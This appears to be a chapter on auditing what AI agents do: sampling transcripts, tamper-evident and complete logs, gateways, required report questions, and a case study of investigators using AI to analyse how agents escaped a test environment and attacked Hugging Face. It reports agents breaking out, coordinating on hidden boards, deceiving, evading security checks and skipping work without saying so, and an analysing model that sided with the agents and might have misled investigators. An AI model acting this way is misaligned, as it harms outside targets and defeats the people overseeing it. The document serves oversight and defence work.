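Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The estimate stays valid however wrong the AI is, because the company measures the size of its errors on the random sample. Unlike the earlier formula, this approach doesn't require the company to know the AI's recall or false-alarm rate beforehand.

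With the 400 human labels alone, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points. Adding the AI's labels reduces it to 2.4 points, which would otherwise take about 550 human labels. A refinement of the method gives the AI's labels less weight when they are less reliable. It reduces the margin to 2.1 points, the same as with about 720 human labels alone. A better AI would make the estimate more precise. If it had 99% recall and 1% false alarms, the 400 human labels would be worth about 2,700.

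An AI that looks for omissions would help much less. Suppose 10% of the agents' notes leave out something important, and a checker catches 36.9% of those and wrongly flags 6.2% of the rest, as the single prompt did in Fox and colleagues' tests. Even with the best weight on the checker's labels, 400 human labels would be only as informative as about 440 without them.

The method also doesn't help with rare events. If only 10 transcripts (0.1%) are bad, there is a two-thirds chance that the 400 include none of them, and the AI will have wrongly flagged about 20 of the 400. Without the weight, the estimate would have a margin of about two percentage points. Even people who ignored the AI and found nothing wrong in the 400 could say the rate is below 0.75%. For events this rare, people should check all 508 flags and also sample the unflagged transcripts.

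Labelling 400 transcripts at 30 minutes each takes 200 hours. The company could spread the work over a month, labelling about 13 transcripts a day, and estimate a monthly rate instead of a daily one.

The people who label the sample also decide what the estimate means. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had an AI review 1,295 possible errors in clinical notes under a strict instruction and then a lenient one, with the same model and evidence. It upheld 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The company's AI could likewise report almost any rate, depending on its instructions. The human labels correct that rate to match the labellers' standard, so the labellers need to agree on one before they start. If half of them are strict and half lenient, the estimate will fall somewhere in between, and collecting more labels won't change that.

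## Records and report formats that make omissions visible

So far, the checker has worked with whatever record and report the company produced. But the company decides how its agents keep records and what a report must contain. Some of these choices reduce the search for omissions to a comparison that a program can do in seconds.

### Serial numbers and control totals

Suppose the payment system numbers every payment order in sequence as soon as an agent creates it. On the day of the report, the numbers run from 88,101 to 88,315, so there are 215 orders, but the report lists only 212. A program that compares the report with the sequence finds the three missing numbers. Those orders may be harmless cancellations, but the checker knows which ones to look up and can ignore the rest.

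The same method works for agents' notes. If the system numbers its 10,000 agents as it starts them and only 9,988 notes arrive, twelve agents have reported nothing, perhaps because they crashed.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, adds one numbered row to its log for every decision on whether an agent may use a tool. Its checking program reports gaps in the numbering separately from other signs of tampering.

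Sequential numbers don't reveal payment orders missing from the end of a series. If the last five orders disappear, the rest still run from 88,101 to 88,310 without a break, so the checker needs the highest number from another source, such as the number on the next day's first order. A payment that an agent makes directly on the bank's website never gets a number, so leaving it out creates no gap.

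A control total is a figure that should be the same in two sources. The company could require the report to sort the day's actions into categories and give a count for each category, and have a program check that the counts add up to the 10 million actions in the record. If they add up to 9,960,000, the report has left out 40,000 actions.

A report whose total matches the record can still hide a deleted backup in a line like "deletions: 6,000". If the report has to divide deletions by what the agents deleted, the manager might read "temporary files: 5,940, old logs: 59, backups: 1" and ask about the backup. The categories have to separate rare and dangerous actions from common ones, and a program should sort the actions using the record, so that the AI writing the report can't count the backup as a temporary file.

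### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Someone who removes entries from a log could also renumber the rest. A hash chain makes this harder to hide because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 5,000, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 5,001. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later entry, which would change the final hash.

A person with full access can rewrite the whole hash chain and leave it consistent. Anyone outside who kept a copy of the original final hash would notice the change, so *aiAuthZ* lets operators store the latest hash in a separate place where nobody can overwrite it.

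A Merkle tree can show where two copies of a record differ, and it also lets a checker test one entry without the rest of the log. The checker hashes the entry, combines the result with the hash of the neighbouring entry, and hashes the pair. Repeating this at each level up produces the top hash, which should match the published one. For 10 million actions, this takes 24 steps and less than a kilobyte of hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

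Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log for agents with a hash chain and Merkle trees, then tampered with it. They edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Merkle trees over batches of 100 entries exposed those changes too. Catching an operator who kept two versions of the log also required publishing a hash for each batch on a public blockchain.

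Based on the reported measurements, sealing the company's 10 million actions would take about eight minutes of computing a day. The log would take up 5.1 gigabytes, compared with 2.7 for a plain one. Publishing the hashes would cost about $230 a day at the assumed fees, or $23 with batches of 1,000.

None of this shows that every event entered the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not aim for completeness. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that hashes and signatures can't provide it. An agent's log might list two emails, each with a valid approval. If the agent also sent a third email without approval and never logged it, the log, hashes and signatures would be the same as if it had sent only two. A checker who sees only the log therefore can't safely conclude that every email had approval.

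In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a real coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and writes its record. They made the harness record 28 runs falsely, and the chain passed verification all 28 times.

### A second record that the agent does not write

In Zhao's example, a firm's outgoing emails all pass through a mail gateway. The gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log, whose signatures are all valid, shows three. The difference proves that the log doesn't cover everything sent from the account, but not that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account.

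Dai and colleagues built a more general version. Every harness has to call a model and act on files or other programs, so they put a process outside the harness that logs these calls and actions. A program then compares this log with the harness's own record. The harness has omitted anything that appears only in the log, and has invented or altered anything that appears only in its own record.

In their strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before making the 84 runs. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations they then made to the records, and no invented entries in the 84 unaltered records.

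Reading the record alone worked much worse. On another set of 115 altered records, a Claude model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. People, deciding by a majority vote of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The ledger also exposed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs in the strictest test, the record looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made.

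The comparison needs some tuning. In an earlier test it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. These false alarms fell to one after the researchers read the records and added exceptions for harmless differences. The runs were also short, at most seven minutes each.

A ledger is weak evidence if the company can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore fetched the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

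### Income that someone else reports

Tax authorities use independent records on a far larger scale. In the United States, employers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each worker, and banks report the interest they paid. Nobody reports most of what a self-employed plumber or a landlord earns. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives the share of income that people misreport in each case:

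| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report it and withhold tax from it (wages) | 1% |
| Others report it but withhold no tax (such as interest and pensions) | 6% |
| Others report little or none of it (such as sole traders' income and rent) | 55% |

These rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016, with an allowance for income that the auditors failed to find. For its 2022 projections, the IRS assumed that behaviour had not changed. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, writes that the agency has delayed an update due in autumn 2025. The update had still not appeared by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

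The difference between 6% and 55% is the best indication of the effect of an independent record, since neither group has tax withheld. But it probably overstates that effect, because sole traders also have to work out their income from many receipts and expenses, so they can make more honest mistakes than someone copying a figure from a pension statement.

People also report more carefully when they know that the IRS already has the figure. It isn't clear that AI agents would do the same, but an independent record would still let the company find what an agent left out. If the storage provider keeps its own log of deleted backups, a checker who looks up each deletion in the manager's report will find any omission in a single pass. This check doesn't work for an edit to the company's internal refund rules, because no outsider sees the edit or records it.

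### Receipts and gateways

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that every service an agent uses should sign a receipt for each action, with a key the agent doesn't have. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing. Checking 100,000 receipts takes about 32 seconds, and at that rate checking 10 million would take a little under an hour.

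Each receipt proves that one action took place, but a set of valid receipts may be incomplete. If the log's operator returns ten receipts when there are twenty, all ten pass every check. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log or by having services send each receipt to several logs. An agent that works without calling a participating service leaves no receipts. According to the proposal, no service has adopted the scheme yet.

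Companies can route an agent's requests through a separate component that logs them. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), this component signs every request that needs a credential, and the agent can't reach a service without it. It records each request, including those it refuses, and sends a signed signal at intervals, so switching it off leaves a visible gap. File edits and other local actions need no credential, so only the agent's own software can report them, and the log labels them as self-reported. The log would include the backup's deletion if the backup was in cloud storage, but if it was on the agent's own disk, the entry would depend on the agent's software.

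A stricter rule requires the system to log an action before allowing it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls this completeness "by construction", because an action of a listed type can't occur without leaving an entry. The rule fails if someone forgot to list the type or if the agent finds another way to do the same thing.

Nian and colleagues report that a gateway that checks and logs each tool call adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That comes to about eight seconds a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions. The gateway also wrongly stopped or held 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would interrupt 120,000 of the company's actions a day, so the company might log every action but hold back only the most dangerous types.

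### Nil returns

When the record is complete, the AI that writes the manager's report still doesn't have to mention the backup. The company can change this by listing questions that every report must answer, even if the answer is a nil return, an explicit statement that there is nothing to report.

Suppose a report has to include an answer to the question "Did any agent use customer credentials?" A complete answer contains either the details or "no", and the checker can test a "no" because it is a claim that could be false. A blank answer is easy to spot. Without the question, a report that doesn't mention credentials gives the checker no claim to test.

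A report needs a fixed place for agents to state what they skipped. The prompts in OverclaimBench included a question about how agents had scoped their reviews, yet many agents skipped files without mentioning it. A required line for "files not opened" would have made those omissions visible. Some agents would probably have entered a false zero, but a program could check the number against the log.

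A random sample can't confirm a nil return (a report that nothing of a given kind happened) or a claim that the agents closed every ticket correctly. The checker has to go through every action, so the work involved depends on whether a program can do the checking.

| Required statement | What the log needs for each action | Cost of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| No agent used a customer's credentials | Whose credentials the agent used | One query |
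| No agent deleted a backup | What type of file the agent deleted | One query |
| No protected data left the company | The category of the data, and whether it went to an outsider | One query, plus a check of the labels |
| No agent misled a customer | No field can settle this | About 34,000 hours to read the day's 412,000 tickets |

To answer the first question, the log needs an indexed field, one a program can search directly, that records the owner of each credential. The query takes seconds and returns either nothing or a list of actions for a person to inspect.

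Searching the text of a log is much less precise than searching an indexed field. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a fault in a made-up record and looked for the one entry in which a particular safety rule had judged an action. A keyword search returned 79 matches, including the right one. Checking them at five minutes each would take a person more than six hours. A search of the indexed field returned only the right entry, although the researchers had designed both the faults and the queries.

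Nian and colleagues prove that leaving a single required field out of a log can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. Adding more entries doesn't help if they lack that field. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of whether a person could have stopped an action, which can't be determined unless the log shows who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had.

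An empty query result also proves little if the log has gaps. About 101,000 of the company's steps are missing from the log, and one of them could have used a customer's password. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts. One confirmed exception contradicts a claim. Supporting a claim requires evidence, usually from a second source, that the log covers every relevant action, as well as evidence that each action complies. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

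Zhao also recommends settling four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "No agent used customer credentials" might become "between midnight and midnight, the gateway's log shows no request signed with a customer's credentials". The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging from December 2027 at the earliest, but Zhao points out that this requirement doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

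The record itself can state that something did not happen. If a run has no entry for a human approval, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell these apart. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for finding out which agents caused an accident, goes further and treats a missing action as a fact about the case. If a supervisor had a duty to order a halt and didn't, the system can assign part of the responsibility to that omission.

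### When the answer needs judgement

Whether an agent misled a customer depends on what it wrote, what was true and what the customer would have understood. A person would take far too long to read every ticket, and an AI reader would miss some cases and raise false alarms. A report based on a random sample could honestly state that "a check of 299 random tickets found no misleading replies", which the checker can test, but not that there were none among all the tickets.

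The company can replace part of the question with things that a program can count. It could require the report to state how many replies quoted a refund different from the one the agents paid, and how many promised a delivery date that isn't in the order system. Neither count would include a case where an agent talked a customer out of a refund by describing the policy selectively.

Some fields depend on a judgement made before the checker runs a query. One query can answer the question about protected data only if something has already labelled the data in each message. If the agent that sends the message also chooses the label, the query only counts the agents' own reports. A fixed rule, such as treating every file from the customer database as protected, is harder to get around but misses data that an agent has already copied elsewhere. The checker can test the labels on a random sample,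 but the result is then a limit on the error rate rather than a firm "no".

### The cost of logging and indexing

Recording what agents do adds very little time. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), tracing made requests 0.1% slower. The traces averaged 4.6 megabytes per request, so 10,000 runs of that size a day would take up 46 gigabytes. A ledger like the one in *Hearsay*, which was 1.08 to 2.78 times as large as the records it checked, would add 50 to 128 gigabytes a day.

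The choice of software can make a bigger difference. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) compared how much several agent frameworks stored when given the same task and content. Total storage ranged from 1.03 to 6.86 times the size of the content the agents read, because some frameworks save the same material repeatedly.

Indexed fields take up little space by comparison. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a structured format with fields such as the policy applied, the person who approved the action and the agent that requested it used 204 more bytes per event than a plain log. That adds about 2 gigabytes for the company's day. All of this storage probably costs far less than the $10,000 it takes to have a model read the record once.

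The company has to choose the log's fields in advance, though. If the log didn't record whose credentials an agent used, a query can't recover that later. A model could try to work it out by reading every transcript, but the company would have to pay for that and deal with the model's mistakes.

The logs needed to answer such questions also contain customers' data and records of employees' activity. *aiAuthZ* limits this privacy risk by erasing the contents of old rows and keeping their hashes, so a checker can still verify the chain. The company keeps proof of each decision and its outcome, but nobody can read the details after that, including a checker who needs them.

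### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Required statements cover only the dangers someone thought of. After losing a backup, the company would add a question about backups. The next harmful event might be an edit to the refund rules or a clash like the one between Cursor's agents, and the report would have no line for either.

A question's wording can also leave gaps. If the question is whether any agent used customer credentials, "no" is a true answer even when an agent opened a customer's files with an employee's password. A broader question, such as "Did any agent see data that it didn't need?", would cover this case, but answering it takes judgement.

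The company could end the list with "Did anything else happen that the manager should know about?" This question is easy to add, but checking a "no" means searching the whole record for omissions.

A control total can at least show how much of the record the required statements don't cover. Suppose they apply to 600,000 of the day's actions. A program can report the other 9.4 million as uncovered, and the checker can sample them. Most are probably harmless, such as agents opening files. The 600,000 aren't necessarily safe either, because an action can pass one test and be material for another reason. For example, an agent's message to a customer may involve no credentials or protected data but still promise a refund that the company doesn't owe.

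## A case from 2026: checking an AI analysis of 1,300 agent transcripts

The company in the running example can decide beforehand what its agents log and which questions its reports must answer, but investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong have to use whatever records exist and may not yet know what to ask. In the summer of 2026, three people investigated an incident whose record was far too long to read, so they had AI agents analyse it.

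In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had been exchanging messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August.

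### Three million pages

Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts to about 10,000 typical novels. That may be too low, since many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At 90,000 words a novel and 250 words a minute, reading that much text once would take a person 60,000 hours, or 30 working years.

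The investigators gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents often directed large trees of subagents, used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. At 300 pages a novel, the transcripts come to 3 million pages, so the AI condensed them up to 3,000-fold before a person read the result. The investigators' report has 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it condensed the AI's pages only about 11-fold. Most of the chances to lose a material fact were therefore in the AI's part of the work.

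The credits come to about $310 per transcript, compared with $1 for one reading of a transcript in the running example. The difference is probably because the real transcripts were longer, the price per token may have been higher, and the AI agents went through the same material many times. If the company investigated every transcript this thoroughly, it would spend about $3 million a day.

### Twelve sweeps

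The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each to find one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents when this didn't benefit the agent's own task. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in pieces small enough to process at once. It listed the most relevant entries in each piece, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries, a random selection of the others and parts of some transcripts, and reported its conclusions with the most noteworthy examples.

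The investigators had no time to read and use much of this analysis for three of the twelve sweeps. Those three covered large joint projects, the structure of the agents' teams, and attempts to evade security checks. For the evasion attempts, the investigators instead used examples from an earlier sweep of a smaller set of transcripts. They skimmed the analysis from a fourth sweep.

More computing power would not have helped with this. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, which is only a guess, the model could have processed all 1,300 in about ten minutes, but the three investigators could not read any faster.

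The sweeps also missed things. One sweep for messages that agents had exchanged outside the main board overlooked one of the places where they had done so. A different sweep, meant to find deleted messages, found that place by chance.

False alarms were easier to deal with, at least for rare behaviour. A sweep for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were genuine. A person can read all ten, but it is much harder to find out how many cases a sweep missed.

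### Why spot checks were hard

According to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, the investigators checked the most important claims by hand and tried to get the AI agents to set out their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge it.

The investigators had trouble with both the record and the AI's account of it. A message from the board, or a few lines of an agent's reasoning, made little sense without a lot of context. One recurring word in the messages looked like the name of a project phase, but on their third visit the investigators learned that it was the name of an agent. The AI's reports were long and often hard to follow, and they often did not highlight the most important findings.

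A rough calculation suggests that they had time to check only part of the AI analysis. If each of 1,000 pages made four claims and each claim took five minutes to check, checking them all would take 333 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, and these three also had to interview nine OpenAI researchers, request data and design the analysis. They had to defer to the AI agents "to a substantial extent".

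Checking a random sample of 59 claims would have taken about five hours at five minutes each, though that rate is optimistic for messages this obscure. If the sample had contained no errors, it would have put the AI's error rate below 5% at 95% confidence, but checking the most important claims would have protected the main conclusions better.

One part of the AI's work was easier to test because another source had the right answers. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the AI agents built a method to estimate it by filling in the times between moments when an agent had happened to see the real time.

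To test the estimation method, the investigators hid about 139,000 of the known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered places where estimating was easy.

The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten known times were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten estimated times to within a few minutes. With a sample of only ten estimates, up to 26% of such estimates could still be less accurate than that, at 95% confidence.

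### Errors that surfaced late

Over the six days, the AI agents made several mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up.

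The missing data was probably the hardest of these to notice, because every point on the chart could be right.

The most serious late discovery was that some entries in the transcripts were unreliable. An early sweep for deception had not revealed this. The investigators found the problem while following up that sweep's results, on their second-to-last day according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They then ran a sweep designed for the problem and found unreliable entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small and obvious, but the new sweep missed several they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher.

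The investigators' overall account also changed late. Cotra lists five things she had badly wrong at the start, including the number of agents and what they were trying to achieve. Greenblatt writes that "until almost the end" the team was missing parts of the story it now considers essential. The investigators reached a decent understanding of many of these parts only on the last day of the final visit, after they had sent OpenAI two versions of their report, both with warnings that their data might be incomplete.

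### Tracing messages to their authors

The investigators had good reason for those warnings. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could have read all of them and still not known how many others there were.

But the investigators also had a copy of the board, with about 63,000 messages apart from the files. If the set of transcripts was complete, it would include the transcript of each message's author. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 of these messages at random, and an AI agent looked for the author's transcript for each one. This is what auditors call tracing, because the test starts from the board and checks whether the transcripts cover it.

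Fifteen of the 100 messages were related to the attack on Hugging Face. The AI agent identified the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely and identified the writers of six of the 15.

OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Since the search probably missed some authors, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts the investigators had been studying held roughly 30% of the agents' messages about the attack.

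On 3 August, before the test, the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data that would give them more assurance. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing data because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. On 12 August, it sent the investigators its larger test and invited them to come back and study a more complete set. A random sample containing 15 relevant messages had shown that most of the evidence was missing.

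The new set had 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search for the name of the board, so the investigators could see which transcripts the search would include. They drew another 100 messages and told an AI agent to search exhaustively for each author, and to try other methods if it failed. It found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably sent the message or had written a program that sent it. It could not find the author of the last one.

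The table shows exact binomial 95% confidence intervals for each result. The first three rows count only messages about the attack, and the last two count messages of any kind.

| Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, first search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
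| About 1,300, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300, exact or probable author | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to nearly 100% |

Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. With six of them traced, the share could still have been more than half, a possibility that only OpenAI's larger sample ruled out.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The best estimate is 99%, but the lower end of the interval is 94.6%, so the sample alone does not quite establish "well over 95%". They estimate that their transcripts contain a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many have gaps or stop early. This fits the 93 exact matches. A separate calculation, based on how often such gaps occurred, suggests that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity is missing because of them.

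The published breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101, perhaps because one message that a program sent appears in two categories. The discrepancy barely changes the result, but checking the sum against a control total would have revealed it.

As with the customer tickets, a larger board would not have needed a larger sample. But tracing each message took more work the more transcripts there were, because the AI agent had to search all of them. A person could then confirm a match by opening one transcript at one place.

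The tracing can also go wrong, since the first search of the 15 messages found only half of the authors that the closer search found. Overlooking authors makes the set of transcripts look less complete than it is, which is the safer error. A false match would make it look more complete, and the six probable matches are the most likely to be false.

### What the tracing test leaves open

The test measures the share of messages written by agents in the set, not the share of agents. About 1,200 agents wrote 63,000 messages, an average of about 50 each. An agent that wrote only five had less than a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 messages, and one that read the board without writing had no chance. OpenAI's search for the board's name should have found these silent readers too, but the sample provides no evidence that it did.

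Messages sent elsewhere could not be selected either. OpenAI estimates that the main board holds at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the system behind it. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with their understanding but did not investigate it carefully. They believe only a small minority of the relevant messages travelled outside that system. They also think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board before OpenAI copied it, though they cannot rule out that possibility.

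The test also doesn't measure how accurately the AI analysed the transcripts. All 100 messages could have led to a transcript in the set even if GPT-5.6 Sol had misread every one of those transcripts. If the set holds 93% of the agents' activity and a sweep recognises 80% of the relevant behaviour in it, the sweep finds about 74% of all the relevant behaviour. The investigators measured the 93%, but the 80% is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real value.

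To measure what a sweep missed, a person would have to read random pieces of the transcripts it passed over, as lawyers do when they sample their discarded documents. Suppose each piece has 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, and takes ten hours to read. Reading 59 pieces would take 590 hours, more than three times the 180 hours that the investigators had on site. Even if none of the pieces contained the behaviour, that would establish very little about a behaviour that occurred only a handful of times. Wijk and colleagues say their sweep for deception of humans, which found only rare and weak examples, cannot rule out much clearer ones, especially if there were only a few.

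The results also depended on how each sweep's instructions were interpreted. Under a strict interpretation, at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in one kind of misconduct. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and included some related behaviour.

### Relying on a model that took part

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be careful with their findings. They expect that the AI agents made other errors that nobody has caught. They think that the examples the AI chose, and how it presented them, influenced their impressions. They also say the AI may have misled them on purpose.

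The investigators saw the second problem directly. GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had plainly acted deceptively towards Hugging Face, but the AI's write-up did not make this clear. The investigators had another agent running the same model review the case, which made the account worse. It replied that the write-up might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the action. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers agreed with the plan.

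Deliberate deception is harder to assess. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the investigators used to analyse the incident. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, points out that a model with something to hide could read all the messages and report that it found nothing. The tracing test would not have exposed this, because every transcript would still have been in the set.

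Sloan's other objection applies even to an honest model. An AI that reads documents to answer questions returns answers to those questions, whereas a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. The investigation partly supports this objection. The sweep for unreliable entries was created only after people followed up the results of another sweep and saw the need for it.

Despite all this, the investigators call doing a similar investigation without AI in the time they had "completely infeasible". They also believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors and written clearer reports, but reading the transcripts would take 30 working years.

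Greenblatt is pessimistic about larger cases because he thinks that understanding what groups of agents have done is getting harder faster than better AI makes it easier. He also lists advantages that future investigators may not have: the agents in this case reasoned in ordinary language, they were not generally much more capable than people, and investigators had no strong reason to expect the analysing AI to sabotage the work. A single AI agent could read only a tiny part of the transcripts, and he found that AI agents may struggle to get useful analysis from their own subagents.

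Albergotti treats the case as a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to keep AI in check, which seems too strong. Three people mapped the main events in six days and could say roughly how much of the record they had. Some of the shortcomings, such as the unread sweeps, came from having too few people and too little time. A larger team could reduce those, but it would not change how the model sympathised with the agents it was reading about.

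### Who decides what investigators see

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not look into how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI had said in a public presentation that agents had been using unsanctioned boards since May, and that the intrusion into its systems continued after 13 July. An investigation could be accurate and complete within its scope and still leave out events that readers would consider important. Wijk and colleagues state these limits, so readers know where to expect gaps.

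OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating the redactions.

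Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI object that, as far as they know, the only people to examine the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records for that agency, and a similar duty for AI companies would help with gaps like those in the transcripts. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, argues that AI companies can give outsiders access because outsiders can already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

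OpenAI describes the work as a third-party assessment that informed its own analysis. The investigators praise the company for answering questions during a busy period and for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and call this a strong precedent. Judging by the tracing test, access improved a great deal between the first visit and the third, but only because OpenAI agreed to each extension.

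Legal powers would let an official investigator choose the dates, questions and transcripts. The investigator would still face 30 working years of reading and would probably hand most of it to an AI, but could spend months checking the AI's work instead of six days. The investigator could also demand access to the model behind about 95% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not query it.
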